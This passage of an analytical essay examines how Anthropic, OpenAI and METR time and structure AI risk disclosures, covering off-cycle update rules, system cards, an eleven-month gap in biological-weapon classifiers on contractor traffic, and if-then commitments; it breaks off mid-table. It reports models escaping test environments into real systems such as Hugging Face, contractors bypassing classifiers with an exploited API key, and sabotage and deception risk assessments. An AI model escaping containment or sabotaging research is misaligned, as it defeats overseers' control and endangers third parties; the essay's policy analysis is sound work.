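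METR took a different approach in its pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March. The report covers misalignment in the AI agents that these companies use internally, so it does not assess how the public misuses their models.

The period was the same for all four companies, so readers could compare them without wondering whether one had reported on a later model. Readers can't compare threat reports this way because their periods and scope differ between developers.

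A shared period does not remove the delay. METR published its findings on 19 May, 64 days after the period ended. By then, Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. A similar assessment of misuse would probably take at least as long, because the companies would first have to finish their investigations. But if each company named the models involved and counted cases the same way, outsiders could see whether a kind of misuse was growing across the industry or moving from one developer to another.

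## Short risk notes between full reports

A finding that arrives just after one of Anthropic's Risk Reports can wait months for the next one. Off-cycle updates are quicker, but Anthropic is required to publish them only for new models, not for discoveries about how people misuse existing ones.

### What requires an off-cycle update

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must publish an off-cycle update in two cases:

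- It releases a model to the public and judges it significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The risks in question are chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than every model it has already analysed in public. It then has 30 days to publish.

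The second rule leaves out chemical and biological weapons, presumably because outsiders cannot use an internal model to make them. The 30 days start at Anthropic's determination, so staff may have used the model for much longer before the public hears about its risks.

The policy doesn't define "significantly", and the standard rises with every release because Anthropic includes an analysis in each system card, and that counts as a public analysis. A series of models that are each slightly better than the last might never require an update, even if the latest is far more capable than anything in the last Risk Report. Version 2.2 avoided this problem by comparing new models with the last one that Anthropic had assessed in full.

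Both rules concern a new model. Neither would apply if investigators learned that criminals had found a dangerous use for a model already released, however serious the finding. Anthropic could have closed this gap on 26 May 2026, when it refined the rules on off-cycle updates in version 3.3 of the policy. It appears to have published no later version by 5 December 2026.

The rest of the policy doesn't close the gap either. If Anthropic changes its safeguards because of misuse, it must report important changes, but "generally via subsequent Risk Reports".

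When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026, it explained that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research, and that the assessments had become more subjective than it liked. A rule tied to new models suits that concern but works poorly for misuse, because evidence of misuse often arrives when the model is no longer new.

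A pause in releases widens the gap. Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. During the pause, the first rule will probably not apply to anything, and the second doesn't cover biological weapons, but people can still misuse the models already on sale. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and on how the developer tests them. The pause gives investigators time to learn how well those safeguards have worked, but Anthropic wouldn't have to publish a risk analysis of their findings until the next Risk Report, due by 14 February 2027.

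### The Mythos Preview update

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) came out on 7 April, the same day as the system card for Claude Mythos Preview and five days after Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect. The update is more than 55 pages long, so it is short only compared with the 186-page Risk Report that followed in August.

Anthropic examined the danger that a model might abuse the access it has inside a powerful organisation, for example by planting flaws in code or distorting safety research. It assessed two things separately, which can be written in simplified form as:

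risk = chance that the model attempts something harmful × chance that the attempt succeeds

The new evidence included pilot use inside the company and monitoring during training. Anthropic also searched the training tasks for any that would reward a model for seeking power and found none that worried it. Mythos Preview appeared to be better aligned than any model Anthropic had released before, but it was also much more capable and worked more independently. Anthropic had also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

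Part of the argument relied on evidence from older models. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 and its predecessors were not good enough at deception to hide dangerous goals reliably across so much use. It had seen no warning signs after their release, so it concluded that they probably had no such goals and that its training methods probably didn't tend to produce them. It gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance on Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been on their predecessors.

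The evidence therefore already included experience with released models, but only to assess the models' own goals. Anthropic explicitly excluded intentional misuse, and it also set aside all risks from use by outsiders because the model was not on general sale.

The same formula would work for misuse if its first part described people instead of the model. Tests before release reveal little about that part, so it is the weakest part of an assessment made without misuse evidence.

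### Inherited conclusions in system cards

Since the Mythos Preview update, Anthropic has put much of this analysis into its system cards. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains whether and how the new model changes the conclusions of the latest Risk Report. The two names refer to the same model. Anthropic offers it to everyone as Fable, with extra safeguards, and to vetted users as Mythos, with looser ones.

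The card's update on misalignment is at most three pages long, while the August Risk Report's section on the same subject is more than 60. The table separates what was new in the card from what Anthropic had already decided.

| Risk | New in the 5.1 card | Inherited |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable | The cautious assumption that the model can help novices, the protections, and the reasons for rating the risk low but not negligible |
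| New chemical and biological weapons | Expert ratings, a team exercise and tests of biological design | The threshold set in May and the wider safeguards used for Mythos 5 |
| Misalignment | Somewhat stronger ability to act covertly | The "low" rating and the reasons for raising it from "very low" |
| Automated research | Internal tests and outside testing by METR | The two grounds on which Anthropic had cleared Mythos 5 |

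As in the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic doesn't list findings from real misuse among the evidence behind its judgments. Yet this card is dated 1 September, and by then Anthropic had already disrupted the activity in all 44 cases it published nine days later.

The five biology cases would have been relevant because they all involved working scientists. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Reviewers also noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its mistakes, and working scientists are better placed than novices to challenge it.

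Tests of Mythos 5.1, some of them on a version without safeguards, show its abilities better than cases involving weaker models do, as Anthropic could point out. But regardless of those test results, the cases show that scientists will accept help from weaker models and that classifiers designed to stop novices let some of the scientists' work through.

Reusing an earlier rating saves work, but the rating can change soon afterwards. The table shows how old the basis for the August report's ratings was when each new card came out.

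| System card | Date in 2026 | Misalignment rating | Days since the August report's coverage date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | Argued from Fable 5's "very low" | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Low | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Low | 69 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Low | 117 |

In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic argued that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying traits. Six days later, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. It raised its misalignment rating to "low" 21 days after the card, so anyone who had read only the card then had an outdated rating. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic again referred readers to the August report for the reasons.

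The 5.2 card follows the same pattern. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the card's misalignment section as a "delta", a statement of what has changed. It also quotes biology results from a staged exercise. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no team has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

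Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold for new biological weapons, but he complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what result would have crossed it. He also doubted that this kind of test would catch a sudden leap in advance. His complaint also applies to misuse, because readers who don't know what would change a rating can't tell whether a case like the bird flu research should have changed it.

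Access to the model had changed too. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic had recently expanded the programmes through which organisations can apply for Mythos. More people may therefore use the version with looser safeguards, which could change the risk of misuse even without any change to the model.

Notes about one model are also a poor fit for trends across models, such as progress in automated research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the 5.2 card that it didn't consider the model to have met the automated research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, it stated in a filing for investors that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But the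 second described a trend across models, so it didn't fit in a document about one of them. Misuse findings often have the same problem, since an attacker may use several models over a few months.

### What a misuse note could contain

Anthropic already revises its Usage Policy in response to evidence of misuse. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) draws on patterns in the September threat report and brings scattered rules on fake accounts and fabricated news sites together in one section. Anthropic announced the update 28 days after the threat report, and the new rules took effect on 12 November. The Usage Policy lists what customers may not do, but it doesn't describe how much risk the models pose.

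A risk note would need six entries: the finding, the models affected, the confidence in the evidence, any provisional change in the risk, temporary measures, and a date for the full review. The table shows how Anthropic, which published no such note, might have filled them in for the bird flu case. The facts about the case come from the September threat report, but the confidence levels, measures and dates are invented.

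| Entry | Illustrative note of 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding | A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu over several weeks. Anthropic has banned the account. |
| Models affected | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and possibly other models with the same lighter biology safeguards |
| Confidence | High that the work took place, moderate that Claude's help was mainly clerical, low about the researcher's purpose |
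| Provisional change in risk | None for known weapons. More uncertainty about new weapons, because experts may accept help from weaker models. |
| Temporary measures | Search for similar work on the affected models, and have a person review long conversations about dangerous viruses |
| Full review | The next Risk Report, due in August 2026 |

The date assumes a limit of 30 days, the same as for a risky internal model. Anthropic found the case in May, so a note would have been due by 30 June at the latest. The public would have learned of the case 72 days before the threat report came out and 24 days before the date of the Opus 5 card. Readers of that card could have asked whether the safeguards on Opus 5 covered research by experts. In the poxvirus case, the classifier later let Opus 5 write a complete grant application.

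Imitators would also have learned from the note that older models had lighter biology safeguards. Anthropic would therefore have needed to put the temporary measures in place first, and might have left out the model names until then. It could still have stated how many models were affected and when it would name them.

Not every case deserves a note. Anthropic's 44 cases covered nine months, so a note on each would have meant about five a month. A reasonable test would be whether the finding contradicts something in the last Risk Report or requires a change in safeguards. A routine romance scam wouldn't pass, but the bird flu case might, because it showed a weakness in the plan to keep dangerous research away from the strongest models.

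### The costs of publishing early

The break-ins during tests show that a quick disclosure can miss incidents. To publish quickly, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, and it reported three incidents on 30 July. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

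The first disclosure was incomplete, but it reached the public 41 days before the fuller assessment, and none of the three original incidents turned out to be false. No rule on off-cycle updates had required the first disclosure.

Early findings about misuse may be less reliable because they depend on what the user intended. Anthropic has overturned many bans, and a biologist whose messages look alarming may be doing legitimate work. Customers can get an account back after a mistaken ban, but a public accusation is harder to undo. If Anthropic had to withdraw several notes, readers might also start to ignore the accurate ones. Anthropic could reduce both problems by waiting to publish until a person has investigated the case, leaving out anything that identifies the user, and keeping withdrawn notes online with an explanation.

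The number of documents is probably a bigger problem. Between 24 July and 9 November 2026, Anthropic published four system cards, a Risk Report, a threat report and two accounts of the break-ins. Even dedicated readers no longer read everything. Such documents had become so frequent that *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a long commentary on a card of more than 200 pages, mainly covers what had changed. Mowshowitz took the same approach to the 5.2 card.

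This is sensible for a single reader, but it means fewer people check the conclusions Anthropic carries over. Anthropic had already relied on the August misalignment rating in two system cards when Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's review of it on 20 October. They agreed with the rating, but if they had rejected it, Anthropic would have had to correct both cards as well as the report.

Revisions make outside checking even harder. By the time METR published its review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic had published its first Risk Report, with a new assessment of sabotage by all its models. Less than a month after METR's review, Anthropic published the Mythos Preview update, which relied partly on arguments from its earlier reports. By August it had reorganised the case into eight main claims, so a reader checking whether it had dealt with a criticism from March had to trace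 the point through several documents with different structures.

Outside reviewers revise their work too. A day after publishing the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, a group that studies the welfare of AI systems, to match the latest version of the group's report. Anthropic listed the correction, with its date, at the front of the card so readers could follow it. Misuse notes would need the same kind of list, and reviewers would have to state which version they had read.

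## The biological filter gap and a risk rating corrected six months later

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In its August Risk Report, it corrected the February rating to low. Between the two reports, it had discovered that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on one large stream of traffic for about eleven months.

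### How the gap stayed open

The traffic came from contractors, mostly employed by outside vendors, who talk to Claude models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) cites the August report's figures of about 50,000 people with this access and about 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,660 each. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

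A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the classifiers for all of this traffic. It also turned off the records that classifiers normally leave for reviewers, so reviewers would have seen nothing unusual even if contractors had been asking about weapons. The only way to find out whether they had was to go back to the conversations.

The gap opened in May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these classifiers, and closed in April 2026. If it opened with the release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, it lasted between 314 and 343 days, depending on which day in April it closed.

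In a description of its stronger protections, Anthropic wrote that it manually vets people who use its models without the classifiers, checking whether their organisation is legitimate, complies with its policies and keeps information secure. But the vendors had vetted the contractors, and many vendors could not have screened out even people with limited resources, the group the classifiers were mainly supposed to stop. Anthropic admits that before April 2026, somebody planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

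The same platforms had a second failure. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, again without the biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The larger gap closed in the same month, so one investigation may have led to the other.

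### The search through old conversations

Anthropic still had the transcripts and used Claude Sonnet 5 to read every message people sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content.

| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms | 757 |
| From deliberate red teaming | 378 |
| Everything else | 62 |

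Staff read all 62 transcripts in the last group and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful research. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

Sonnet 5 went on sale on 30 June 2026. Unless Anthropic ran the search with a pre-launch version, the search started at least 61 days after the gap had closed.

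### What the search could rule out

The search is good evidence against widespread, open misuse. If hundreds of contractors had openly asked for help with a weapon, Sonnet 5 would almost certainly have flagged more than 62 conversations outside the red-teaming exercises.

It is weaker evidence against a single careful person. Suppose that Sonnet 5 flags a dangerous conversation with probability *p*, and that somebody has *n* such conversations. If the misses are independent, then:

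chance of missing all of them = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* were 0.5, an invented value, the search would miss a single conversation half the time, but would miss every one of ten conversations only about once in a thousand. It therefore works best against long projects. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes Anthropic's view that meaningful help with a biological weapon requires repeated interaction over weeks, which would make long projects the most important cases to catch.

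The misses are unlikely to be independent, because a person who disguises one question as vaccine research will probably disguise the next one too. Short conversations are only mildly reassuring, because the average contractor had enough exchanges for a long project spread over many sessions. Mowshowitz agrees that sustained help is more dangerous, but points out that a single answer could matter a great deal to an attacker who is stuck on just one step.

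The red-teaming transcripts are even harder to judge. Red teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous things, so a malicious one would look like one doing the job well. Anthropic thinks an attacker could have got such a role. Staff read only 30 of these 378 transcripts. Even if 34 of the 378 (about 9%) had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would have included none of them about one time in twenty. Reading the other 348 would have removed the sampling error, but it would still have been difficult to tell a real attacker from a tester.

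The 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams raise a similar problem, but Anthropic presumably knows more about its staff than about its vendors' contractors.

### Why Anthropic changed a past rating

Raising the risk rating made sense even though no harm was found, because the rating describes how likely a catastrophe was under the conditions at the time, and those conditions were worse than Anthropic had believed. Tens of thousands of people Anthropic had not vetted could use its models without a safeguard on which the rating depended. They apparently did nothing terrible with this access, but Anthropic could not have counted on that in February.

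In the August report, Anthropic wrote that its first Risk Report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The February rating was based partly on bug bounties, red teaming and searches for jailbreaks. Testers can use these methods to measure how hard it is to get past a classifier, but they cannot find a gap like this one unless somebody also tests the route where the classifier is switched off.

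Anthropic also wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us" in its safeguards. This seems right, because missing one such fault for eleven months is evidence that the company could miss others. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was worried about the right thing, and was struck by how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect. He wrote that if somebody told him they had got around the classifiers, there was a good chance they had bypassed them entirely, without needing a jailbreak.

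Mowshowitz doubts that the labels have strict definitions, so readers cannot tell whether the change from "very low" to "low" means Anthropic thinks the risk in February was twice as high as it had believed or fifty times as high. A rough numerical range for each label would have made the correction more informative.

Anthropic published the correction between 106 and 135 days after the gap closed. If it closed the gap because it had found the fault, it knew for most of that time that the February rating needed review. The rules on off-cycle updates did not require an earlier notice, because they apply only to new models. Between the end of April and the disclosure on 14 August, Anthropic released Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

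### The models released during the gap

The table lists the flagship models that Anthropic released while the gap was or may have been open, along with Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 came out in April, so the gap may have closed by then.

| Model | Release | Days since the gap opened | Days from release to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 0 | 449 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 | 374 |
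| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 130 | 319 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 186 | 263 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 259 | 190 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 320 | 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 329 | 120 |

Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 also date from this period, but they had only the lighter protections. Sonnet 4 was still the most capable model with only those protections in February, so any more capable model released by then must have had the classifiers.

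Anthropic released the first five models in the table under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which allowed release only with the required safeguards in place. Each time, Anthropic therefore relied on the belief that the only outsiders who could use the model without the classifiers were people it had vetted. The gap did not affect ordinary customers, so Anthropic was mistaken about who else could use the models without the classifiers, not about the safeguards on the product it sold.

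According to hugobowne's *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessments, the company thought Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold for helping non-experts make known weapons. It still rated the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible", explicitly relying on its classifiers and its controls on who could be exempt from them. The contractors with the API key then used this model without the classifiers. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and before the next Risk Report, so its release probably relied on the February rating too.

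Knowing about the gap would probably not have stopped any of these releases, because Anthropic could have switched the classifiers on for its contractors, which is much easier than retraining a model or delaying a launch. The mistaken belief mattered mainly because it let the fault continue from one release to the next. Each launch was a chance to check whether the classifiers ran on every route to the model, and Anthropic missed the fault at least five times.

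The gap was evidence about every model that shared the classifiers, whereas a case of misuse is usually evidence about only the one or two models that the person used. Anthropic had already retired two of the affected models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, by the time of the disclosure. The finding was still useful because newer models depended on the same kind of safeguard and on Anthropic's ability to notice when it failed.

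Other developers may have similar gaps, and Anthropic says it published its failures partly so that they would check for them. When the August report came out, The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. That could mean that rivals' safeguards had worked, that rivals had found faults and had not disclosed them, or that they had not looked.

### How long to keep the records

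Anthropic could search the old conversations only because it had kept them. Sonnet 5 did not exist while the gap was open, and an older model would probably have been worse at reading the messages. Stored records therefore become more useful as models improve, and a company can also search them for things nobody thought to look for at the time.

Anthropic found the break-ins that occurred during its cybersecurity tests in the same way. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began rereading its test transcripts in response to OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that several OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI.

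A short retention period would have made the search for biological misuse incomplete or impossible. Suppose Anthropic ran the search on 30 June 2026, the day Sonnet 5 went on sale. If it had kept transcripts for 30 days, none from the eleven-month gap would have been left. If it had kept them for six months, it could have searched only about the last four months of the gap. Searching the whole gap required records going back 404 days.

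Keeping contractors' conversations that long is fairly easy to defend, since the contractors are paid to produce them. Keeping customers' conversations is harder to defend, because they may contain medical details, legal advice or trade secrets. A hacker could also steal any stored copy, or a court could demand it.

Anthropic has also been moving towards keeping customer data longer. By 2 April 2026, it had completed an internal report on how changing its data retention could improve its safeguards, and it later adopted the 30-day rule for Fable 5. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives two reasons for keeping the data. An attack or a weapons project may consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. A criminal may also take over a customer's account and use it against that customer, and Anthropic says it caught several such attacks only by comparing many requests over time. The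 blog's author considers this a standard argument in computer security, but expects some heavily regulated customers to leave rather than give up their zero-retention arrangements.

Both reasons concern misuse that investigators can spot within weeks, so neither would justify keeping everyone's conversations for more than a year in case a safeguard turns out to have been broken.

One compromise, keeping only the conversations that a classifier has flagged, would have failed here because the classifiers never ran. Keeping a random 1% of the traffic would have preserved about 1.3 million exchanges, enough to show whether dangerous requests were common but probably not enough to reconstruct what one person did. Anthropic could also encrypt older conversations and require several people to approve a search. This would protect customers from casual access, but they would still have to trust the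 company with the data.

Anthropic could have found the fault itself without any stored conversations, by counting the exchanges on each route to its models and comparing that count with the number its classifiers had examined. On the contractors' platforms, the number examined would have been zero from the start.

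## Conditions set before release

A developer that expects evidence of misuse to arrive late can decide before a release how it will respond. It can make a conditional commitment, which is a promise to take a stated action if it makes a stated finding. For example, it could promise to restrict a model's hacking abilities within three days of confirming that criminals had used the model to break into several companies. Before any such finding, it can rely on precautions that apply from launch, whether or not anyone has misused the model.

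A simple comparison shows when a precaution is worth its cost. Let *p* be the probability that a model makes some serious harm possible, *h* the average daily harm if it does, *c* the daily cost of the precaution, including the legitimate work it blocks, and *L* the evidence lag in days. If the precaution prevents all of the harm, it pays off when

*p* × *h* × *L* > *c* × *L*

A longer lag doesn't change which choice is better, but it increases the loss from choosing wrongly. At launch, developers know the burden of a precaution fairly well but hardly know the other two quantities.

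### The if-then commitments of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. That autumn, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised developers to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be ready to pause development or release if those safeguards were missing. OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December, which limited development and release according to a model's risk level.

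At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds of this kind, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Later that year, Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, popularised the name "if-then commitments". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features company policies share.

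In most of these commitments, the "if" is a capability, such as being able to help a novice make a weapon. A developer can test for a capability before release, so evidence of it need not arrive late. But a promise tied only to test results does not require the developer to act on evidence of misuse. The bird flu researcher, for instance, used models that Anthropic's tests had correctly placed below the threshold.

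### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stronger protections without knowing whether its policy required them. The policy required a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explained that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this, but could not rule it out.

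Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's previous top model, was well below the threshold but had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. After launching it, Anthropic therefore decided to protect the next model whether or not it reached the threshold, partly to have the safeguards ready in time and partly to start learning from their use. Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried.

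The main safeguard was a pair of classifiers. Anthropic listed prohibited, borderline and clearly harmless uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past all the safeguards, because it thought a weapons project would need help many times.

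Three statements in the document concern evidence that might come later:

- If somebody discovers a jailbreak, Anthropic aims to strengthen the classifiers against it "within days to weeks". One method is to have a language model write many variations of the attack and train a classifier on them.
- If a customer with an exemption from the classifiers appears to misuse it, Anthropic may switch them back on for that customer.
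- If Anthropic determines that Opus 4 is below the threshold, it may remove the extra protections.

The first is a useful promise, because even several weeks is shorter than the 69-day median between Anthropic's flagship releases. But it depends on somebody finding a jailbreak, and most of the biology work in the September 2026 threat report didn't need one. The precaution also protected only the traffic it ran on, and Anthropic's contractors had unfiltered access from the start.

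Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 when it published the document, and noted that a model's status takes longer to determine the closer the model is to a threshold. It released a successor to Opus 4 after 75 days. The precaution gave Anthropic more time to finish the evaluation but also made the result less urgent.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic's main precaution with Claude Mythos Preview was to limit who could use it. In April 2026, it gave access to selected partners, including Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a wider release. Anthropic nevertheless released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, on 9 June.

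The restricted stage lasted 63 days, counted from 7 April. If the spies in the 2025 espionage campaign used Opus 4.1, Anthropic would have needed 51 days to finish investigating, so in principle the restricted stage was long enough to find misuse. However, the partners had been using a different model and could upgrade to Mythos 5 only on the day Fable 5 came out. Some customers had tried Fable 5 earlier, including GitHub, whose product chief described its early testing in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5*, but the restricted stage provided no evidence about Fable 5 in ordinary use.

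The bigger problem is who the partners were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one account in 10,000 belongs to somebody planning a serious attack. A random sample of 200 accounts would include at least one such person with probability

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

Among a million accounts, there would be about 100. Anthropic chose the partners for being trustworthy, not at random, so the real chance is probably much lower than 2%.

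Partners can still show a developer what the model finds in real software and how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate security work. But a company that has signed an agreement under its own name has no reason to buy stolen access keys, split an attack into harmless-looking requests or try hundreds of jailbreaks. The nearest thing to unvetted use during the restricted stage was an accident in which a few contractors reached Mythos Preview with an API key they should not have had.

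Fable 5 therefore went on sale with almost no evidence about how malicious people would use a model of its class. Anthropic relied on classifiers, the fallback to Opus 4.8 and 30-day data retention. *Behold Mythos!* lists these measures for Fable 5 but not for Mythos 5, although Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reported at the launch that the retention rule covers both models.

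The fallback to an older model limits how much danger a new release can add. Let *f* be the share of dangerous requests that the classifiers flag, and let *U*(new) and *U*(old) be the uplift a user gets from each model. If everybody previously used the old model, then:

added uplift = (1 − *f*) × (*U*(new) − *U*(old))

As a made-up example, if the classifiers flagged 95% of dangerous requests, the release would add only 5% of the difference between the two models. Attackers would raise that share by looking for requests the classifiers miss. Still, the formula shows why a developer can accept more uncertainty about a new model when a weaker one answers the riskiest requests.

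Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic adjusted its safety interventions with Fable 5.1, and presents the launch as an answer to customers' concerns. According to Anthropic's current product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company still reroutes flagged requests, and it offers adjusted safeguards to security and biology teams that pass a verification process.

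All three measures are precautions, and none commits Anthropic to a particular response if people find a way to misuse Fable 5. The model did go off sale for 19 days in June 2026, but that was because of a US government directive.

### OpenAI's Astra models

Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's includes thresholds for cyber capabilities. The highest is called Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

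- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the Critical level needs strong safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards.

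GPT-6 Astra was the first model to test this promise. The first two dates in the table come from *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before launch |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities and is slowing Astra down | 27 |
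| 18 August | OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework | 16 |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had paused | 6 |
| 1 September | OpenAI declares that Astra meets the Critical threshold and that its safeguards are sufficient for release | 2 |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra | 0 |

The evidence for the Critical rating came from tests. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into exploits. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second benchmark from 20 serious flaws in V8, a browser component, that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

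OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and held back larger runs for longer. TechSpot reported in August that the largest planned run was still on hold while OpenAI tested safeguards on smaller ones. But on the day OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed the threshold, it also announced that the safeguards were good enough, so the promise to halt no longer required anything by the time the condition was officially met.

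The precautions at launch included training the model to refuse more attacks. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk get stricter limits. This responds to evidence about users, but it applies to one account at a time.

OpenAI also staged access. A small group of testers got the advanced cybersecurity abilities first, and more defenders were to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Ordinary customers had a much shorter wait. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on 3 September that paying users and API developers would get the model "in the coming days", although OpenAI's changelog dates the API release to that same day. Either way, OpenAI had no time to collect misuse evidence between the stages.

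According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's staff used the model before launch, first under restrictions and then more widely, and that experience shaped the safeguards at launch. Like Anthropic's partners, employees can reveal how a model misbehaves, but very little about how criminals would use it.

*Path to Astra* contains no condition for tightening or withdrawing access after release. OpenAI wrote that it expected the safeguards to cause more friction at first than it ultimately intended, and that it planned to reduce interruptions and expand access. It did not specify what evidence it would need before doing so. If it relaxed the safeguards within two months because few problems had appeared, it might do so before investigators had finished their first serious case.

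OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's later approach. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarises the main rules. Models must pass a safety review before they move from research to staff use, and another before public release. If a research model reaches the internet, a system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. This rule has a clear trigger and action, but it applies to models that the public cannot use. For public release, EconoTimes lists only tests and reviews done beforehand.

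### Promises that depend on later evidence

The table lists the precautions in three of these documents separately from the statements about what later evidence would change. The last row is based on EconoTimes' account.

| Document | Main precautions | Statements about later evidence |
|---|---|---|
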